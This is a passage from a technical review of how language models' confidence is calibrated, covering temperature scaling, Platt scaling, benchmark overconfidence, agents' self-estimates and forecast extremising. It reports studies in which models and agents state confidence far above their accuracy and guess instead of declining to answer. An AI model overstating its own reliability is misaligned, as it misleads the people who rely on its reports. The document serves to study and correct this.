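| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 3.19 | 0.39 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| | GSMHard | 3.62 | 0.52 | −1.38 | 0.44 |
| | SVAMP | 3.22 | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 3.90 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.89 |
| | GSMHard | 4.48 | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.52 |
| | SVAMP | 3.88 | −0.30 | 6.02 | 0.995 |

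The answer-token temperatures range from 1.67 to 4.48 and depend more on the model than on the dataset. The highest and lowest model temperatures on each dataset differ by at least 2.2, while each model's temperature varies by at most 0.6 across datasets. Each model needs almost the same temperature on GSM8K and SVAMP but a higher one on GSMHard, because the harder problems reduce accuracy but hardly reduce confidence. Differences between tasks can be much larger elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen fitted a temperature of 0.97 on one task and 8.94 on another.

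For P(True), the transformation depends on the dataset at least as much as on the model. The constant in Platt scaling is negative for all five models on GSMHard and positive on the two easier datasets, because Platt scaling matches average confidence to accuracy. The slope varies more between models. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, it is so close to zero that raising P(True) from 0.5 to 0.999 on GSM8K raises the corrected confidence only from 0.61 to 0.70.

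The negative slope for Qwen3-4B on SVAMP reverses the confidence ranking of the model's answers. The calibration set had 700 problems, and at the model's test accuracy of 94.3%, about 40 of its answers would be wrong. A slope estimated from so few errors, with P(True) values mostly near 1, is very uncertain. It would be sensible to reject a negative slope and use a constant confidence or another signal instead.

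Fitting a temperature to each model and dataset reduced the ECE of the average answer-token probability in all 15 cases. ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.091 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, but only from 0.028 to 0.022 for Qwen3-8B on SVAMP.

### Using one model's correction on another

Ma and colleagues then swapped corrections between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They again used the average answer-token probability as the signal, so the correction they call Platt scaling consisted only of a temperature. The table shows each model's ECE with no correction, with its own correction, and with the other model's correction from the same dataset.

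| Model and dataset | None | Own isotonic | Own temperature | Other model's isotonic | Other model's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.304 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.131 | 0.113 | 0.295 |

On GSM8K, applying Qwen's corrections to Llama raised Llama's ECE by 0.458 with isotonic regression and by 0.658 with temperature scaling. Llama's corrections did not worsen Qwen's calibration, but they barely improved it.

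The ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, and all the answers fell into one bin, so Qwen's temperature must have reduced Llama's confidence to almost zero. The temperature here acts on the logits of the whole vocabulary, and a high enough value spreads the probability over many thousands of other tokens. The two-outcome form of temperature scaling could not reduce confidence that far.

An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the answer token's logit is 25 higher than every other logit in one model and 60 higher in another. The table shows the answer token's probability at three of the temperatures fitted to Llama and Qwen.

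| Lead of the answer token | T = 1 | T = 1.82 | T = 2.37 | T = 3.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Before correction, the two models look equally confident. A temperature that slightly lowers the second model's confidence eliminates the first model's, and a temperature suited to the first has no visible effect on the second. The real models behave the same way, presumably because Qwen's logits are further apart.

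Isotonic regression fails for a different reason. Qwen's raw scores on GSM8K are practically all 1, so almost all the steps of the function fitted to them occur at scores extremely close to 1. Llama's scores average about 0.99, and most of them apparently fall below that range and get the lowest step's value. The reported figures indicate that this value is about 0.20, because giving every Llama answer a confidence of 0.20 would produce an ECE of 0.624 and a Brier score of 0.534, which both match the published values.

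The same function appeared to work well on GSMHard, where it cut Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.150. Here too, the ECE and Brier score are exactly what a constant confidence of 0.20 would produce. Llama solves 35% of these problems, and 0.20 happens to be closer to that than Llama's raw confidence of about 0.97. A lower ECE after transfer is therefore weak evidence that one model's correction suits another. Checking AUROC or counting the distinct confidence values that remain would have exposed the problem.

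A correction can also fail on a new dataset even when the model stays the same. Llama's corrections fitted on GSM8K reduced its ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.413 with isotonic regression and to 0.539 with a temperature, while those fitted on GSMHard itself brought it below 0.1. The GSMHard corrections raised the ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355 and 0.379. Transfer can work well if accuracy stays similar. The temperature that Ferdous fitted to clear photographs also cut the ECE to 0.002 on rotated and lightly compressed ones.

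### One temperature for several domains

A single temperature can also be a poor compromise if a model's errors differ between subjects. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions on general, medical, legal and financial topics. They fitted one temperature per model to 1,993 held-out questions. For the smallest model the temperature was 1.108, which changed the ECE as follows.

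| Domain | Approximate share of test questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32% | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 66% | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 1.4% | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Financial | 1.2% | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| All questions together | 100% | 1.07% | 0.28% |

Before correction, the model was overconfident by 3.0 percentage points on general questions and well calibrated on medical ones. The temperature reduced the overconfidence on general questions to 1.4 points but made the model underconfident by 1.1 points on medical questions and 2.0 points on financial ones. When the domains share the same bins, the overconfidence and underconfidence largely cancel, so the pooled ECE is very low. The average of the ECEs within each domain, weighted by the number of questions, rises from about 1.2% to 1.4%.

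The pattern recurred in most of the other models. Yan and Guo also trained versions at each size that can extract names and other phrases from texts. The fitted temperature lowered the pooled ECE of all six models, but in five it raised the ECE of at least one domain. These models were already well calibrated, so the harm was small, at most 1.6 percentage points. With larger differences between domains, the same cancellation could hide larger errors. Yan and Guo recommend reporting the ECE of each domain and fitting a separate temperature to each one if the system knows each question's domain.

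Their results also suggest when a modified model needs a new temperature. Storing the weights in 8 bits each and keeping the old temperature changed the pooled ECE by at most 0.04 percentage points. Different training had a larger effect. The 4-billion-parameter model trained only to choose among options had a temperature of 1.025, compared with 1.099 for the version also trained to extract phrases.

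### Sharing part of a correction

A system that covers many kinds of question may have too few labelled answers to fit a separate function to each kind. It can instead fit one function to all the answers and allow that function to vary between kinds.

Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, did this for models that answer yes-or-no questions, choose from a list or give a score. They fitted a temperature to all of a model's calibration questions, then a relative temperature to each question type with at least ten of them:

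scaled probabilities = softmax(logits / (T(model) × T(type)))

Nothing penalizes the relative temperatures, so multiplying a question type's relative temperature by the model-level temperature gives the best temperature for that type, unless the product reaches one of the limits the researchers set. The model-level temperature mainly matters as a fallback for types with fewer than ten questions.

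For their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the fitted temperatures were 1.068 for yes-or-no questions, 1.041 for choices and 1.015 for scores. On a two-option question, the highest of these would lower a confidence of 0.9 to 0.887, and the lowest would lower it to 0.897. A single temperature for all three question types would therefore have worked nearly as well for this model.

Rastogi and Saravia note that a temperature for each type can't help if the model is overconfident on one source of questions and underconfident on another source of the same type. A small model corrected this way was also less well calibrated on new sources. Its ECE averaged 0.033 over the 15 sources that supplied calibration questions and 0.060 over five that did not. The model was less accurate on those five, so the increase may reflect harder questions as well as unfamiliar ones.

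A penalty allows a more gradual kind of sharing. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a language model to forecast events, with questions from nine sources such as prediction markets and economic databases. All sources share a slope a and a constant b, and each source has its own offset δ:

corrected log-odds = a × logit(p) + b + δ(source)

The fit minimizes log loss plus λ times the sum of the squared offsets, with λ = 1. A source with few resolved questions stays close to the shared function, because a large offset would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the log loss. Suppose the shared function gives 0.7 to every forecast from one source, and half of the events happen. If the log loss is summed over questions, the penalized fit gives these results.

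| Resolved questions from the source | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.52 |

Without the penalty, the forecast would be 0.50 in every row, even with only two questions behind it.

The benefit in Murphy's experiments was small and uncertain. Murphy measured it with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points and the version with offsets added 0.98. When the model was not given crowd forecasts, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80 points. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, calibration brought no statistically clear gain. The evaluation may also overstate the benefit of both methods, because it held out one forecast at a time and could leave other forecasts about the same question in the calibration data.

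Murphy's example is overconfidence on questions from the market Polymarket and underconfidence on those from the database DBnomics. It isn't obvious that offsets would correct this. For a forecast of an event, overconfidence usually means that high probabilities are too high and low ones too low. An offset moves both in the same direction, so correcting them would take a separate slope for each source. The DBnomics forecasts also came from a nearest-neighbour statistical method that bypassed the language model, so they needed their own correction anyway. An offset makes more sense if p is the probability that an answer is right, because lowering every value then reduces overconfidence.

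### How many labelled answers does each fit need?

For Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples already improved calibration substantially on all three datasets. GSMHard needed fewer examples than GSM8K and SVAMP for a stable improvement. Wrong answers given with high confidence reveal overconfidence, and a random sample of 50 contains about 9 wrong answers on GSM8K but more than 30 on GSMHard.

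A temperature estimated from 50 answers is still uncertain. Model A, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 75%, has a temperature of 2. With 50 answers, the 95% interval for that temperature runs from about 1.3 to 4.8, so the corrected confidence could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.85. With 500 answers, the interval narrows to between 1.7 and 2.5. Fifty answers are thus enough to detect serious overconfidence, but not to distinguish a temperature of 1.5 from one of 3. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) fits a separate temperature to each pair of model and dataset, using 20% of the examples or 50 examples, whichever is more.

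Whether a group should have its own temperature depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose two groups of answers all have a confidence of 90%, but their true accuracies are 75% and 80%. A shared correction would lower the confidence to about 77.5%, which is wrong by 2.5 points for each group, but it could be fitted on twice as many answers. Separate corrections have a lower expected squared error only with more than about 140 labelled answers per group. If the accuracies are 65% and 85%, about nine per group are enough.

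By this standard, the large differences between the Llama and Qwen models clearly justify separate temperatures, while the differences between question types in Rastogi and Saravia's largest model hardly do. A practical approach is to fit each model and signal separately, then check whether the temperatures for different tasks differ by more than their uncertainty. Khan and Misri instead separated question types from the start. A system that later receives feedback on which answers were right can also update its corrections during use.

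All the models can answer the same labeled questions, and both confidence signals can use the same grades, so the number of corrections grows faster than the number of questions someone has to label. Five models, two signals and three tasks require 30 corrections, but at 50 questions per task, 150 labeled questions would be enough for all of them. Adding a model requires more computation and grading, but only adding a task requires more labeled questions.

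Ma and colleagues suggest choosing calibration examples with more wrong answers to make better use of small sets. The fit then has to correct for the extra wrong answers. If wrong answers are twice as likely to enter the sample as right ones, the odds of being right in the sample are half their true value at every confidence level. Platt scaling can correct for this by adding log 2, or 0.69, to the fitted constant. Temperature scaling has no constant to adjust, so each wrong answer should count half as much in the log loss.

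## Which systems are overconfident, and why?

Language models from all the major developers give confidence ratings far above their accuracy on hard exam questions, and agents built on these models overestimate how often they complete long tasks. Much of the gap arises because the models give high numbers regardless of difficulty. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant probably contributes too, although the evidence is stronger for token probabilities than for stated percentages.

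### Frontier models on hard exam questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Models give a confidence percentage with each answer, and Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error next to accuracy. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) lists these results from February 2026.

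| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

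The last column is accuracy plus RMS calibration error. Apart from rounding, average confidence can't be higher than this, because the RMS error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence equals this limit when a model assigns the same confidence to every answer and that confidence is higher than its accuracy.

Calibration errors have fallen as models have become more accurate. When the benchmark came out, Scale Labs found calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported significantly lower errors for these two models than for their predecessors. Among models with a reported calibration error, the most accurate on the live leaderboard now answers 54.8% of questions correctly and has an error of 39.

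Another benchmark, AA-Omniscience, tests whether models decline to answer when they don't know. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The newsletter karozieminski explains that, of the questions a model did not get right, this rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy, at 57%, so it got about 37% of all questions wrong and declined about 6%. The hallucination rate measures how readily a model guesses, not its stated confidence, since a model could guess often and still attach low percentages to its guesses.

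### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code in four files. Another instance of the same model estimated the probability of success, either partway through the run or after reviewing the finished code.

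| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models greatly overestimated the chance that their finished work had succeeded. Their estimates fell during a run, but by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Claude's average estimate went from 31 points above its success rate to 10 points below it, so whether Claude was overconfident or underconfident depended on when it gave the estimate.

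Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this instruction lowered confidence almost equally on successes (by 0.11) and failures (by 0.12), a shift that a calibration function can make without a new prompt. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01. But the AUROC of those reviews was only 0.58 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.70), so the corrected estimates may be little better than giving every task a confidence of 35%. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, although neither difference was statistically significant.

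Other agents show the same overconfidence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents using GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested newer agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. A separate judge model read the record of each run and stated a probability of success. The tasks covered software repair (SWE-Bench Verified), long tasks that require specialized skills (SkillsBench) and office workflows with many tools (EnterpriseOps-Gym). The table shows averages over the three agents.

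| Benchmark | Actual success | ECE, GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | ECE, Qwen-3.8 27B as judge | Qwen's ECE after temperature scaling | Qwen's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.3% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| SkillsBench | 48.9% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39.2% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

### What remains after temperature scaling

King and colleagues fitted one temperature to each judging method, using separate development tasks. For Qwen's direct estimates, this removed about two thirds of the calibration error on the two harder benchmarks and none on SWE-Bench Verified. A temperature high enough for the harder benchmarks pushes confidence towards one half, which is probably too low for SWE-Bench Verified, where agents succeed 73% of the time. The AUROC stayed the same because applying a single temperature doesn't change how the estimates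 are ranked.

Temperature scaling leaves much more of the error when agents rarely succeed. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) measured the ECE of an agent's stated confidence as 0.121 on SimpleQA (short factual questions), 0.454 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 0.656 on HLE. They also applied temperature scaling to a different confidence measure, the average token probability of the agent's last step. This reduced the ECE from 0.424 to 0.139 on GPQA, but only from 0.686 to 0.436 on HLE.

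Shen's bound explains the HLE result. The published Brier scores suggest that the agent was right about 10% of the time. At that accuracy, if the confidences are all above one half, no temperature can reduce the ECE below 0.40. Zhang and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.031 with a logistic regression on features of the token probabilities throughout the run. Its AUROC was 0.644, only slightly above the 0.604 from the last step alone, so most of the improvement in ECE probably came from the regression's constant term, which Platt scaling also has.

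Confidence scores can have a low ECE after calibration and still fail to separate successes from failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested small open models on interactive coding tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B succeeded on 22.5% of command-line tasks, and its calibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.482, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

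King and colleagues also tried a method that requires no labelled answers. A judge model breaks "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the results. Five claims at 0.9 give 0.59, so the method lowers confidence whenever success has several conditions. With Qwen as judge, the ECE was between 0.09 and 0.13 on the three benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, average confidence on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 15%, compared with a success rate of 39%. The same judge was heavily overconfident when asked directly.

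### Hard questions or a habit of high numbers?

A model that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 85 points on an exam where it gets 5% right and calibrated on one where it gets 90% right. A large gap between confidence and accuracy might therefore reflect a hard test and a fixed confidence level more than any failure particular to the model.

If systems state about the same confidence regardless of their accuracy, accuracy and calibration error should add up to roughly the same number everywhere. On the live HLE leaderboard, the sum is between 70% and 98% for 49 of the 53 entries with a calibration error, while accuracy ranges from 3% to 55%. The judges in the agent experiments fit the pattern even better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, success rate plus ECE is between 93% and 97% on all three benchmarks, and for Qwen it is between 88% and 91%. Success rates differed by 34 points, but the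 judges' average confidence apparently changed very little. The stated confidence of Shen's small models was also nearly constant.

How researchers choose questions can add to the gap. HLE accepted a question for human review only if several frontier models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at a confidence of 0.8 and gets 200 wrong. If an exam keeps only those 200, the model's confidence on the exam is 0.8 and its accuracy is zero. The effect is weaker for models not used in the selection, but it remains if models tend to make the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key also add to the gap when a confident model's correct answers are marked wrong. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions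 could be wrong, and HLE's own team partly replicated this finding.

Difficulty and habit don't fully explain the large differences in calibration between models. Two entries on the HLE leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Given its error of 20, the first model's average confidence can't be above 67%. Another pair, with accuracies of 20.3% and 21.6%, has errors of 34 and 72. Within each pair, the models answered the same questions with nearly the same accuracy, so the test can't explain the difference in their calibration errors.

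The tendency to give high numbers also depends on the question. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent reviewed a data analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions, each making slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates clustered between 30 and 70. They were only moderately correlated with the actual share when the data contained a real effect (0.34) and barely correlated when the data didn't (0.18). The estimates were too close to the middle, so models seem to give high numbers when asked whether an answer is right, rather than whenever they are asked for a percentage.

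As with Shen's larger models, a model that habitually states high confidence can appear well calibrated as its accuracy rises. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions. A model with that accuracy that always stated 85% confidence would have a calibration error of about 5 points.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Debates make it possible to measure overconfidence separately from the difficulty of the topic, because if one side wins and the other loses, the two sides' confidence in winning should average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models from early 2025 debate six policy questions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four settings.

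| Setting | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies, told that the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

A single model could reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, but that can't explain an average of 72.9% across all ten models on both sides. In the debates between copies, the prompt described the opponent as equally capable, so the models lacked even that reason for confidence. College debaters in an earlier study gave a similar average of 65%, but their estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening bets.

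The rise in confidence during the debates is harder to justify than the opening bets, because confidence rose even as the speeches each model had seen became more balanced. At every bet, a model had seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's, which might favour its own side. This imbalance was proportionally largest at the opening, when the model had seen nothing from its opponent.

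Telling models that the chance was 50% removed the average error in their opening bets, perhaps mostly because they repeated the number. All of o3-mini's opening bets in this setting were exactly 50%. Overconfidence also varied by model, with average opening bets against different models ranging from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and model size, benchmark performance or whether a model was trained to reason step by step.

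### How training could produce overconfidence

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text by minimizing log loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If dividing the model's logits by some number would lower the loss, training could have the same effect by rescaling the last layer's weights. A well-trained model should therefore need a temperature close to 1 for text like its training data.

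Later training has a different aim. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the pretrained model correctly gives the first a 70% chance of being right. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives the first answer with probability p gets an average reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the trained model would give the first answer every time, even though it would be right only 70% of the time.

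Developers often limit this effect by penalizing departures from the pretrained model. If q is the first answer's chance of being right and the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy has

new log-odds = logit(q) + (2q − 1)/β

With β = 0.2, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.945 and 0.9 becomes 0.998. The log-odds grow by factors of 3.4 and 2.8, so a single temperature of about 3 would nearly restore both values. This simple model may explain why Kadavath and colleagues could largely fix an RLHF-trained model's calibration with a temperature of 2.5.

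In a well-known example from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the ECE of GPT-4's answer probabilities on a subset of MMLU rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after later training. This increase is also why some methods use the pretrained model as a reference for calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the theory from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed in meaning. Their theory predicts that a pretrained model is calibrated in this sense if it can easily predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed across meanings. Their experiments supported this. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each broke the calibration. With step-by-step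 reasoning, a model often can't predict its answer in advance, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

None of this directly explains stated confidence. Models state percentages as text, and pretraining only rewards them for predicting the percentages that people wrote, which need not match the models' own accuracy. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RLHF further inflated stated confidence. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In King and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned longer before stating a percentage were still much worse calibrated than the claim-by-claim method, even when they cost more.

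### The components that raise stated confidence

Zhao and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for the source of high stated confidence. Just before the model wrote its percentage, they subtracted the average logit of low numbers such as 10 and 20 from the average logit of high numbers such as 85 and 90. Then, for questions the model had got wrong, they replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one. In some cases the difference fell sharply, which meant the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. The researchers used these cases to trace where the extra confidence came from.

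They estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In Qwen, almost all the important components were MLP blocks in the last third of its 36 layers. In Llama, the important components were two attention heads near the middle of its 28 layers and four MLP blocks between the middle and the end.

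Several tests supported this result. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, preserved at least 70% of the effect, and keeping more raised the share until it levelled off above 85%. Removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the difference between high and low numbers. Replacing the activity of single components showed that some early MLP blocks that had ranked highly at first had no effect on their own. For Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on PopQA also ranked in the top ten on both NQOpen and MMLU.

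The same few components thus raise confidence on very different questions, and Zhao and colleagues found that these components respond to an answer largely regardless of whether it is right. This fits the idea that overconfidence is a fixed habit. However, the researchers traced only cases in which the right answer lowered confidence, so other kinds of overconfidence may have other sources. All the models had also been trained further after pretraining, and the experiment didn't compare them with their pretrained versions, so it can't show which stage of training created the components' effect.

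Changing the components' activity also changed the model's calibration. The researchers computed the average difference in activity between the wrong-answer and right-answer conversations, then subtracted a multiple of it whenever the model stated its confidence. On PopQA, the best setting cut the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. In a check on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068. Improvements on MMLU were smaller, about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

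The setting with the lowest ECE was not the best overall. For Llama on PopQA, subtracting 0.5 times the average difference gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. Subtracting 0.6 times the difference lowered the ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161, probably because the stronger change narrowed the remaining gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. The method is meant to complement functions such as Platt scaling, not to outperform them.

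## When are language models underconfident?

Forecasting systems that average several estimates often give probabilities too close to 50%. Some current models are also slightly underconfident on multiple-choice questions, and models can lose too much confidence when given advice that contradicts their answers. The same model can be underconfident or overconfident depending on the task and on which confidence signal is used.

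### A forecasting system that hedges

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Ten copies of an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model separately search the news and estimate the probability of an event. A supervisor agent looks for points where they disagree, runs more searches to settle them, and proposes a revised probability. The system uses the revised probability if the supervisor rates its own confidence as high, and otherwise uses the plain average of the ten estimates. It then moves the result away from 50%.

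The researchers added that step because the agents hedged. In one case, an agent estimated the chance that a swimming world record would survive another month. Because the record had stood for 14 years, the agent calculated a 0.13% chance that it would fall in any given week. It still settled on a 98% chance of survival, then lowered this to 97% to cover unknown risks. Another example is less convincing. An agent gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, close to the historical rate of 61%. The index rose, but a single outcome can't show that 60% was too low. Changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging.

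The table shows Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor's revisions | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with the final correction | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters, median for each question | 0.1110 |

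The correction moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead, although its final lead was not statistically significant. Alur and colleagues compare the corrected score with the plain average's score of 0.1140, which gives an improvement of 0.0064. If the corrected forecasts include the supervisor's revisions, as the system's headline result does, the correction accounts for 0.0049 of that improvement.

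### Extremising is temperature scaling

Forecasting researchers call this kind of correction extremising. It raises the odds of a forecast p to a power α:

extremised forecast = p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α)

Raising the odds to the power α multiplies the log-odds by α, which is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/α when there are two outcomes. An α above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%.

The AIA Forecaster uses α = √3 (about 1.73), a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. Alur and colleagues call this step Platt scaling, but it has no added constant, so it is temperature scaling with T = 0.58. The last column below shows how much the expected Brier score improves if the extremised forecast is exactly right.

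| Forecast | Extremised, α = √3 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.001 |

Extremising barely moves forecasts near 50%, and those near 100% have little room to improve, so the system's largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80% and between 20% and 40%. If the original forecast was exactly right, extremising worsens the expected score by as much as it would improve it if the forecast were underconfident.

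Some extremising methods also combine several forecasts. They average the log-odds of n forecasts and multiply the result by α:

combined log-odds = α × (logit(p₁) + … + logit(pₙ)) / n

Alur and colleagues show that this is equivalent to Platt scaling without a constant, applied to the geometric mean of the forecasts. Averaging the log-odds gives the logarithm of the geometric mean of the odds, and multiplying by α is the scaling step. The geometric mean has to be taken over the odds, or over both p and 1 − p with the results rescaled to sum to 1. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, the odds are 9 and 1 and their geometric mean is 3, so the combined forecast is 0.75 before extremising. The geometric mean of the probabilities alone would be 0.67. Multiplying the extremised odds by a factor d adds log d to the log-odds, which gives Platt scaling with a constant.

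The equivalence doesn't extend to the ordinary average of the probabilities, which is 0.70 in this example. On ForecastBench, extremising the ordinary average scored 0.1076 and extremising the average log-odds scored 0.1085, a negligible difference.

Fitting α to all but one of the ForecastBench questions, leaving out each question in turn, lowered the score only from 0.1076 to 0.1071. Parameters fitted to a different forecasting benchmark gave 0.1104, worse than using the fixed value. Isotonic regression scored 0.1097 and 0.1134 in the same two tests.

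### Why averaging causes underconfidence

Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters each find an independent piece of evidence that justifies a probability of 0.70. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49/9, or a probability of 0.845. The average of the two forecasts is still 0.70. Extremising this average with α = 2 squares its odds of 7/3, which gives the correct probability of 0.845.

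Averages are underconfident even if every individual forecaster is calibrated. Suppose k calibrated forecasters have forecasts with the same variance v, and each pair has correlation r. Because each forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, v. The average forecast has the same covariance with the outcome but a smaller variance, v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The best straight-line prediction of the outcome from the average therefore has

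slope = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A slope above 1 means the average varies too little. With ten forecasters, the slope is 1.82 if r = 0.5 and 1.10 if r = 0.9. It equals 1 only if the forecasts are perfectly correlated. This slope applies to probabilities, so it is not the same number as α.

Alur and colleagues suggest that RLHF probably causes the hedging, but they didn't test this, and RLHF tends to make models overconfident in their answers. Averaging forecasts explains at least part of the underconfidence. Extremising also improved the superforecasters' medians, each based on about eight people, with a best α of 1.72. Human forecasters have had no RLHF, so their underconfidence must have another source. The AIA Forecaster's best α was higher, at 2.27, which may reflect hedging by the individual agents, but separating the effect of hedging from that of averaging would require fitting α to single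 runs as well.

### When extremising goes too far

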